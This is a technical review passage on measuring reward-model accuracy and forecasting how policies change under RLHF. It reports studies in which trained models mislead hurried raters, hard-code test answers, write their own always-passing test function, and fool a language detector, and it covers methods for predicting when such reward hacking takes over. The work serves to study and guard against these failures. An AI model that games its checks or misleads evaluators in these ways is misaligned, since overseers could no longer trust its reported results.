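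More votes don't help when the raters all make the same mistake. People in a hurry may accept a long, confident answer without checking it, and training against a flawed reward model can produce many such answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. In one setup, raters accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 65% afterward. When raters had ten minutes to check a computer program, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

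These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead raters, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the effect is.

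An evaluator can measure how well a particular group of raters catches errors by including hidden test items. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers inserted factual errors into real sentences from AI-written research reports and mixed the altered sentences into the material that PhD-level specialists were checking. The researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than verifying a sentence from scratch. To test raters on optimized responses, an evaluator can plant errors in both plain samples and best-of-n selections and compare how many the raters catch in each. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than the ones a policy learns to produce.

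### Judges and larger reward models

A stronger language model or a larger reward model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but it may have the same biases as the reward model under test. In an invented example, the labeller labels ordinary pairs correctly but always picks a padded response over a better, shorter one, and these padded pairs make up 20% of the pool. Reward model A has nearly the same bias, but reward model B does not.

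| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on ordinary pairs | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy on padded pairs | 5% | 85% |
| True accuracy overall | 69% | 85% |
| Accuracy according to the labeller | 87% | 71% |

The labeller reverses the ranking and marks B down for being right. Selecting responses by reward makes this worse because it adds more padded responses to the pool.

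Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this problem in *Helping or Herding?*. They evaluated trained policies with a large reward model and with PaLM 2, a language model. The large reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models used to train the policies, while PaLM 2 had not seen that data. PaLM 2's verdicts showed more reward hacking, and its win rates for the policies fell as they moved further from their starting point. The researchers concluded that a labeller trained on the same preferences as the training reward models can overestimate a policy's quality. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the gold judge and the training judges were all Qwen3 models, and the training judges were trained on the gold judge's verdicts. The team therefore describes its main result as conditional on that gold judge.

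Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so choosing a labeller from another company doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that judges' errors were correlated too. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

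The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. These three judges count as 1.4. Ten judgments per pair from five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. Small and large models shared few errors with each other, so a mixed panel of 11 had the highest effective number, 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models, because the small ones were much less accurate.

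An evaluator who uses a model as the judge should check its labels against human or checkable labels on some of the same responses, including those selected by reward. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two reward models from different families as judges. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the choice of judge could change which of the reward models being tested ranks first.

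### Checkable answers

When a program can check the answer, the label doesn't depend on how persuasive the response is. But checkers also make mistakes, and the type of mistake depends on what they check. In studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, rule-based checkers for mathematics were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they recognized only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They often reject a correct answer because of its format. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of correct, reworded answers.

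Unit tests for code more often accept wrong answers. In one study, for 28.5% of the software tasks sampled, a program that searched for weaknesses found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Language models used as checkers also tend to accept wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

Both types of checker can get worse as the policy improves. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger policies, while model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed tests but easier to hack during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that, without access to reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An evaluator should therefore check a few accepted and rejected responses by hand in each part of the pool,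 especially those from late checkpoints.

A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. To reduce lucky guesses, Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% of a model's responses were correct. They also dropped prompts with more than 90% correct, which were too easy to be informative.

### Which responses to label first

Reward models trained on the same data can disagree where that data leaves the right score unclear. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Accuracy on held-out data was almost the same for all 25, with a standard deviation below one point on both preference tasks. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores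 to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as a policy trained against one of them, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

An evaluator with a limited budget can use this disagreement to find uncertain pairs before paying for labels. The evaluator trains several copies of the reward model with different seeds, puts their scores on a common scale, calculates each copy's score difference for every pair, and labels the pairs where these differences vary most across copies. Differences work better than raw scores because each copy can add its own constant to every score for a prompt.

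Pairs chosen for high disagreement are harder than average, so the evaluator has to correct for the selection when estimating overall accuracy. Suppose a pool has 5,000 pairs, and the evaluator labels 250 of the 500 with the most disagreement and 250 of the other 4,500. If the reward model is right on 55% of the first group and 80% of the second, its accuracy on the labelled pairs is 67.5%. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the pool gives the correct estimate, 77.5%.

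Pretraining several models is rarely affordable, so researchers usually change only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues did. This misses more errors than changing the pretraining seed as well. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate one another's top-scoring responses. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and adding the second to the panel raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11.

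Reward models built from different pretraining seeds still share some errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of the responses in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after training against an average of five reward models, roughly half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. All the reward models scored these changes highly, so they disagreed too little to reveal the problem. The team suggests that all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

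Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such errors. If every reward model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for a response that really is that much better. Suppose each of J reward models has a shared error with variance V and an independent error of its own with variance U. Then

expected disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

variance of the average score's error = V + U/J

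With five reward models, U = 0.25 and V = 1, the expected disagreement is only 0.2, while the average score's error has a variance of 1.05. Adding more reward models would reduce only the 0.05 that comes from their independent errors. A noisy labeller's mistakes look just like an error the reward models share, because they make the labeller differ from all the models at once.

There is also little evidence that labelling by disagreement works better than labelling at random. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which it did not produce better reward models and disagreement was only weakly related to error. That study was about choosing training data, so labelling by disagreement may still help to find test pairs. But the evaluator should save part of the budget for random pairs and part for responses that every copy scores highly, especially those that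 differ from the rest of the pool in length or format.

### The average and the worst source

In the following invented pool, the evaluator has labelled 500 pairs from three sources.

| Source | Pairs | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 200 | 85% | 76% |
| Other model families | 200 | 90% | 76% |
| Late checkpoints from a pilot run | 100 | 40% | 76% |
| All pairs | 500 | 78% | 76% |

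A has the higher average, but it is wrong on 60% of the pairs from late checkpoints, which may be closest to what the policy will produce. If late checkpoints supplied more than about 24% of the pool, B would have the higher average.

As with a union pool, the evaluator should therefore report accuracy for each source. A developer who wants a single figure can use the lowest, but this tends to be too low when samples are small. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate on all ten sources in a pool, with 50 labelled pairs from each. The lowest measured accuracy will be around 60% on average, by chance. Before rejecting a reward model because of one source, the evaluator should check the result on newly labelled pairs from that source. Sources also differ in difficulty, so a low figure is stronger evidence against a reward model if others did well on the same pairs.

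### What predicted human preference

Frick and colleagues tested which scores predict how well a trained policy will do with real users. Their 2024 benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 user votes comparing responses from 20 models. It also includes responses from four models to questions with checkable answers.

The team trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different popular reward model. They sampled 16 responses from the original model for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the response the reward model scored highest as the chosen response and a random lower-ranked one as the rejected response. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without sampling new responses during training. Users of a chatbot-comparison site then cast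 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four of the nine were slightly below the original model's 1178.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, and the team reports a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark. A reward model's success at ranking the 20 models overall had almost no correlation with the ratings. Averaging over many responses hides mistakes on single pairs. For example, one reward model agreed with only 67% of individual votes, but its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking.

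The team also divided the prompts into categories, such as coding and mathematics, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average or best scores. For accuracy, the correlation was highest, at 0.80, near the low end of the category scores. The team attributes this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area during training. This supports looking at the worst source as well as the average, though the categories were types of prompt, not sources of responses. The evidence is also thin, because with nine reward models a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so 0.80 is not a clear improvement.

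Using DPO is a more basic limitation. All the training pairs came from the initial policy, so the reward models never scored what the policy wrote later. A reward model that badly overrates some rare response would do far less damage here than in reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that scores based on picking the best of up to 32 responses may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

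### The gold reward of the top pick

A score of this kind gives the reward model several responses to a prompt and measures the gold reward of its favorite. To compare results across pools, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calculates

recovery = (G_top − G_random) / (G_best − G_random)

G_top is the average gold reward of the judge's top picks, G_random is the average for random picks, and G_best is the average for the best available responses. Recovery is zero for a judge that does no better than chance and one for a perfect judge.

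Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the gold reward, but recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, as can happen with AUROC, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare the two directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

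The top pick is closer than a random pair to how training uses a reward model, but it is weak evidence about later stages of a run. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-n, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking under PPO. For reward models that write out their reasoning, it may help to check the reasons too. *R-Align* (2026) reports that plain accuracy only weakly predicted results after training, while a score that also checked the reasons correlated with those results at 0.947 on one benchmark.

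### Errors with different consequences

All the scores based on accuracy count every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues argue that errors can be harmful, harmless or even helpful in policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. In a simplified version of such training, the logit of a response y (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

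π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains ground only if its score is above the average, and common responses move faster than rare ones.

This can trap a policy on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the logits of the best and mediocre responses both rise, but the mediocre one's rises 89 times as fast. Soon the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time. The average is then close to 0.8 and the best response is even rarer, so learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

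Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. Only the best response is then above the average, and the policy moves straight toward it. An accuracy test would count the low score as an error, but here it speeds up learning. The opposite mistake, giving a bad response a middling score, can stall training even if the score is too low to cause reward hacking.

The team saw a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could teach the policy to follow both.

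Most reward model errors on responses that score below the policy's average are harmless. Errors on very rare responses are also harmless at first, but the proof of this covers only a limited period of training, and the longer that period, the rarer the response has to be. An error on a rare exploit could therefore still matter in a long training run.

Experiments with faulty checkers also show that scoring a response too low usually does less damage than scoring it too high. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, another learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at the task. By contrast, in an arithmetic experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and the policy's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under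 a correct checker.

To account for this, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the worse response below its average score for the policy's own responses. If that average is 0.6, scoring the worse response 0.3 and the better one 0.2 isn't an error, but scoring them 0.9 and 0.8 is. In their training runs, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4. On a borrowed pool, it can overrate a reward model. If the reward model scores every borrowed response below the policy's average, its harm-aware accuracy is 100%, however badly it ranks them.

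### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If a reward model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy with 500 pairs, this is about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, because a reward model that misjudges one response to a prompt will often misjudge others. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 500 pairs come from 100 prompts and ρ is 0.3, the standard error rises from 2 points to 3. In practice, one can allow for this, as Landesberg does, by resampling whole prompts with replacement many times and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

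Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few pairs. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on sets of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench 2. When they treated each set's 1,000 votes as independent, 79% of the sets showed a significant difference between the two groups of responses, compared with only 52% when they counted each pair once.

To compare two reward models, an evaluator should test both on the same pairs. Suppose A is right on 75% of 500 pairs and B on 70%. If they had been tested on separate sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. On the same pairs, most of the verdicts will match, and only those where exactly one reward model is right affect the difference. If b is the share that only A gets right and c is the share that only B gets right, the standard error is

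√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With b = 8% and c = 3%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the same gap is more than three standard errors. If some pairs share a prompt, the evaluator can resample whole prompts here too, keeping both reward models' results for each prompt together.

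## How well pools built before training anticipate later outputs

Even a precise comparison of two reward models covers only the responses in the pool, and studies disagree about how well a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Several teams have used samples drawn beforehand to forecast how a policy's responses will change. Their forecasts of common features, such as headers and length, have been largely accurate. Their forecasts of quality have been right early in a run but sometimes badly wrong later.

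### How a covariance becomes a forecast

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how a policy would respond to an edit to its reward model, which could be anything from a small adjustment to a complete replacement. They start with a simplified training step that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA) and rescales. Here A is the response's score minus the average score for the prompt, and η is a small step size. For small η, exp(ηA) is roughly 1 + ηA, so the average of any feature f, such as the number of headers, changes by about

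η · E[f · A] = η · Cov(f, r)

The two sides are equal because A averages zero. A feature therefore becomes more common if responses with more of it tend to score higher than other responses to the same prompt. With the edited reward model, the same step would change the feature by η · Cov(f, r_new). Subtracting one from the other and adding up over many steps gives the effect of the edit:

change in f ≈ κ · E over prompts of Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

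Early in training, κ is about η times the number of steps. At the full reward tilt, it would be 1/β.

Suppose four responses to a prompt have 0, 4, 8 and 12 headers, and the edit changes their scores by +0.02, +0.01, 0 and −0.03. The covariance between header count and score change is −0.08. With κ at 45, close to the values in the experiments, the policy should produce 3.6 fewer headers per response. If the same responses have 300, 500, 400 and 800 tokens, the covariance with length is −3.25, so responses should also get about 146 tokens shorter, even if the edit wasn't meant to affect length.

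The team compared the covariance forecast with one based on what they call prices. A feature's price is the average drop in score from deleting only that feature from a response. The price forecast combines the changes in price with the covariances among the features. It agrees with the covariance forecast if the edit adds a fixed value for each listed feature, but it misses anything that isn't on the list.

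### Fifty-four runs with forecasts fixed in advance

To test the formula, the team needed to change a reward model in known ways. They retrained it on its original 3,000 comparisons plus about 3,000 new pairs. In most of the new pairs, one response was a copy of the other with one of four features removed: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of external resources. By shifting the labels on these pairs, the team could make the reward model value a feature more or less. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs, labeled with the original reward model's preferences, so that it would value each feature as much as the original did.

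Eight edited reward models used different combinations of higher and lower rewards for the four features. The team trained each of six starting policies nine times for 200 steps, once against each edited model and once against the placebo, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they drew 3,200 responses from each starting policy, scored them with all the reward models and fixed the forecasts. Two of the edits, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers, pushed 48% and 30% of responses to the length limit. The team set these two edits aside under a rule they had also fixed in advance.

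The other six edits produced 24 changes in the four features. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign at all six starting policies, and all 20 had gone in the forecast direction by steps 160 to 200. These changes were fairly easy to predict, though, because the price forecast also got all 20 right, and every change in headers and list markers went the way the edit pushed.

Predicting the sizes of the changes is a harder test. The team measured the explained share, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than predicting no change. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance explained 82% of the standardized change, compared with 50% for prices. The team fitted κ to the results, so these figures mostly test whether the forecast had the relative sizes right. When the two edits they had set aside are included, the shares are 83% and 15%.

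Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the covariance explained 84% and the per-feature rewards explained 7%. For headers, the per-feature rewards did better, explaining 87% against 71%. Two of the six edits lowered the reward for headers. The per-feature rewards predicted shorter responses, but responses got longer by more than a standard deviation, as the covariance had indicated. An evaluator who examines only how much a reward model rewards each feature can therefore miss a large side effect that is already visible in a sample of scored responses.

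The method also worked for more ordinary edits. From three of the starting policies, the team replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. They kept κ from the earlier runs, so nothing was fitted to the new results. All seven consistent forecasts got the direction of change right, and the covariance explained 66% of the change. The method was weakest for headers under a reward model built on Llama, where the increase was about 3.5 times the forecast. With GRPO, after the team divided each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, all 22 consistent forecasts got the direction right and the covariance explained 75% of the change.

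### The horizon of the quality forecast

The same formula can forecast quality if the evaluator replaces the feature with the gap between a response's proxy reward and its gold reward, or with the gold reward alone. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess which features the policy will exploit, but does need labels for the sampled responses, which the team took from two stronger reward models.

The table lists the six edits from the largest forecast increase in the gap to the largest forecast decrease. The forecasts are covariances without κ, so only their order and sign matter. The observed changes are in standard deviations of reward. The last column shows how much further each policy had moved from its starting point than the placebo run had by steps 160 to 200, in nats per token.

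| Price of headers | Price of list markers | Price of summaries | Forecast | Observed, steps 20–30 | Observed, steps 160–200 | Extra KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 | −0.001 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 | 0.045 |
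| Lower | Lower | Lower | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 | 0.091 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast order had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed order. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, and the edit that was forecast to narrow the gap most had widened it most. The early differences were at most 0.03, while the later ones reached 0.23, so the forecast missed the much larger effects. Six edits is a small sample, but the same reversal occurred in two repeats with three starting policies each. The correlation fell from 1.00 to −0.60 when the team equalized the spread of the reward models' scores, and from 0.89 to −0.83 with GRPO.

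Almost all of the late change in the gap came from falling gold reward, and the measured features don't explain it. Based on how the gap varied at the start with headers, list markers, summaries, resource lists and length, the observed changes in these five features should have narrowed it by 0.011 on average, but it widened by 0.118.

The late increase roughly follows the distance each policy had moved, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the first batch and 0.77 in both repeats. The team noticed this only after seeing the results, so they planned a new test. They raised or lowered the weight on formatting by the same amount, at three strengths of KL penalty and from three starting policies. In all nine comparisons, the policy moved further when the weight was lowered, but larger moves did not consistently bring lower gold reward. A large KL divergence is therefore a sign that the forecast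 may no longer hold, but it has not been shown to cause lower quality. The team also found nothing in the initial samples that reliably predicted how far a policy would move. The variance of the score changes ranked the edits by distance almost perfectly in the first batch (0.94) but not at all in the first repeat (−0.09).

The covariance can change during a run because it depends on the policy's current responses. At step 400 of the new test, the team drew fresh samples at two of the penalties and recalculated it. For the reward model designed to discourage formatting, the pressure to remove formatting had grown to 2.08 times its original strength with β = 0.02. With β = 0.005, the pressure had reversed at all three starting policies, so this reward model now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo. The team doesn't know why. For the reward model designed to encourage formatting, the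 pressure to add it had shrunk to 0.68 times its original strength with β = 0.02, about the same as under the placebo policy.

In the earlier example with plain, good and padded responses, the initial forecast is correct at first but later becomes wrong. Under the initial policy, the covariance of the gold reward with the proxy reward is +0.012, mainly because the reward model scores good responses above the more common plain ones. The forecast is therefore that quality will rise, and at first it does. As β falls and the tilt gets stronger, padded responses become more common. The covariance reaches zero when they make up about 7% of the distribution, and it is −0.03 at β = 0.1, where they make up 30%. Recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint would reveal the change of sign, which can't be predicted from the initial value alone.

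The effects of the three real upgrades did not reverse. All nine early forecasts were right for both the gap and the gold reward, and the upgrades were still in the forecast order at step 200. One possible reason, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that none of the upgrades reduced the reward penalty for headers. Another is that the forecast effects were about four to seven times as large as the largest among the six artificial edits, so it would have taken more drift to reverse them. A random ordering of three upgrades would be correct one time in six, so the consistent signs are better evidence than the order.

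### Forecasts from the initial policy

The starting policies in these experiments were "initial" only relative to the edit, since they had already been through 650 steps of reinforcement learning, 600 of them against the original reward model. A policy fresh from supervised fine-tuning usually changes more during training, so the forecast could become inaccurate sooner.

In one test, the team drew 256 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned policy itself and used them to forecast how 13 reward model patches from an earlier project would rank. Most of the patches were length penalties or random audits, in which a stronger judge checks some of the responses and the policy loses reward for overrated ones. When the patches were ranked by the gap, the rank correlation between the forecast and observed orders was 0.91 at step 50, 0.97 at step 100 and 0.99 at step 150. For the gold reward, the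 correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51, and among the audits alone they were negative. This difference may arise because a patch can narrow the gap by holding down the proxy reward without improving the responses. The team knew the outcomes when they designed the test, and it ends at step 150, before the ranking of the artificial edits had fully reversed.

The AI company Reflection used a similar method when training its open-weight model Beam, as its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. For a behavior that appears in a share p of responses, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate of about

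2c · g · p(1 − p)

where g is how far the behavior's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a prompt. A few dozen groups of scored responses from the fine-tuned policy are enough to measure p and g. The constant c comes from one completed run, and the company reused it for the others.

For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it, where p is the share of responses that show it. Both methods' forecasts therefore depend on how common the behavior is and how much the reward model favors it. But in Reflection's equation, the log-odds of a behavior change about 25 times more slowly when it appears in 1% of responses than when it appears in 50%, so a rare behavior takes much longer to start increasing noticeably.

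A version of the equation for reward predicted gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best reward the policy could reach in several tries. Reflection also reports that the equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviors would increase or decrease under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to design changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and formulaic answers.

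An evaluator can apply Wang and colleagues' recipe to an ordinary pool of about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. The evaluator scores the responses with both reward models, on the scale that training will use, and calculates the covariance of the score difference with each behavior of interest and with any available measure of quality. The sign of each covariance gives the expected direction of change, but forecasting the size of the change also requires a value of κ from an earlier edit in the same pipeline. Once training starts, the evaluator should track the KL divergence and repeat the calculation at a checkpoint. All the sampling, scoring and reward-model training in the study took less than 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning.

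The formula uses only the difference between two reward models, so it can also compare two candidates before any policy is trained against them. It predicts how the two trained policies should differ from each other, but not how either will differ from the initial policy.

### When hacking takes over

A developer may also want to predict when a known form of reward hacking will become common. The obvious clue is how often the initial policy already does it. Jessica Li tested this in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 wrote stories about an ancient forest and secretly earned extra reward for using a particular word.

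| Rewarded word | Share of initial responses | Steps until half the responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Above about 1%, each doubling of a word's initial share saved roughly three to five steps. Rarer words took much longer, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. The initial shares of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests they come from 640 responses. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, and its true initial share could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

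Even in these experiments, the design of the ordinary reward mattered as well as the initial share. In another set, the team kept the rewarded word ("silver") and the task's seven instructions the same but varied how the instructions counted toward the reward. The word took over after 38 steps when a response had to follow every instruction to earn any ordinary reward, which the model almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the model could steadily earn more by following more of the instructions. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking spreads fastest when the model has little room to improve at the intended task, because the task is either too hard or already mastered.

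Deng and colleagues studied the timing of hacking on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems under 33 training recipes. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The reward came from tests with a deliberate loophole rather than a learned reward model. In one environment, the prompt mentioned a function that would run the tests but did not show it, so the model could write its own version that accepted anything. In the other, the model could get full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The team defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

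Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. The same policy could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the training recipe. Drawing more responses per prompt tended to make onset earlier, probably because the policy found the loophole sooner. The learning rate and the order of the problems also affected the timing. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. These results are consistent with Prime Intellect's table, which compares words under a single recipe, because the initial rate is informative when everything else stays the same.

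To predict onset, the team built a simulator called SimHack. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it chooses problems according to the recipe, draws responses from these probabilities and adjusts the probabilities according to which responses earned above-average reward. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others. SimHack estimates the strength of these effects from a few completed runs, called reference runs. Because both real and simulated runs involve chance, SimHack predicts a range of possible onset times.

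The team fitted SimHack on ten runs of the small model under one recipe, then predicted onset for the larger model under eight recipes and checked the predictions against ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one. For comparison, using five of the real runs to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

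The simulator could beat real runs because runs of the same recipe varied so much that the median of five was a noisy predictor. One of the eight recipes, with a low learning rate, had zero error under both methods. Hacking probably never took over in those runs, which would explain the zero error, since the team set the onset of such runs to the final step. Leaving this recipe out raises the errors to 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the 20th percentile of onset times, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over.

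SimHack can also help choose a training recipe. The team used it to screen orders of the training problems and picked four for real training runs. Hacking onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, although two of those, hack-prone problems first and easy problems first, were likely to do badly. Across all eight orders, real and simulated onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

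The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model took. But the initial samples were far larger than an ordinary response pool. For the first environment, the team drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. That is about a million responses, as many as 17 average training runs in the study generated. One sample can be used for every recipe that starts from the same policy.

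Once a run is under way, the policy's answers to direct questions can give an earlier warning than its hacking rate. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on flawed tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the real ones, and asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass the flawed tests and why. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those that had answered poorly and 37% for those that had answered well. The ability to answer well developed during training, about 40 steps before hacking took hold, so this method requires checkpoints from the run itself and can't replace a forecast made before training.

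### Sampling from a forecast policy

None of these forecasts gives the evaluator any new responses to label. A method from Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, does, by combining policies that someone has already trained on other rewards. It relies on the formula for the reward-tilted distribution. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights αₖ, and every old policy πₖ reached its own tilt from the same initial policy π₀ at the same β, then the new tilt is

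π_new(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · Πₖ (πₖ(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^αₖ

The researchers score a small set of responses with the new reward model, then fit the weights that best reproduce these scores from the log ratios in the formula. To generate a response, they run all the policies together and combine their token probabilities in the same way. This is an approximation because the formula applies to whole responses, not individual tokens.

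The method worked well for combinations of reward models that the existing policies had trained on. The combined policy achieved 78% to 108% of the gain in reward from actual training, and in all 11 tests its token probabilities were closer to the trained policy's than the initial policy's were. In a more practical test, the researchers used five policies trained against smaller reward models to forecast the policy that would result from training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The forecast policy matched the trained policy's reward and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run against the large reward model was. When the forecast used policies trained on nine unrelated reward models instead, the forecast policy gained less reward.

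Hamidieh and colleagues judge when to trust a forecast by checking how well the fitted weights reproduce the new reward model's scores on held-out responses, which they call coverage. They count a forecast as failed if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the initial policy was. Three of the 23 forecasts with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage.

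An evaluator with several old policies from the same starting point could use this method to build a pool tailored to a new candidate reward model, using little compute. The pool should suit the candidate better than one drawn from borrowed checkpoints. But most of the experiments used a policy with just 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't use the responses to measure a reward model's accuracy. They also warn that good coverage may not predict whether a policy will exploit rare responses outside the scored sample.

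### Behaviors that the forecasts leave out

The methods answer different questions, and each needs something besides samples from the initial policy.

| Method | What it can forecast | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
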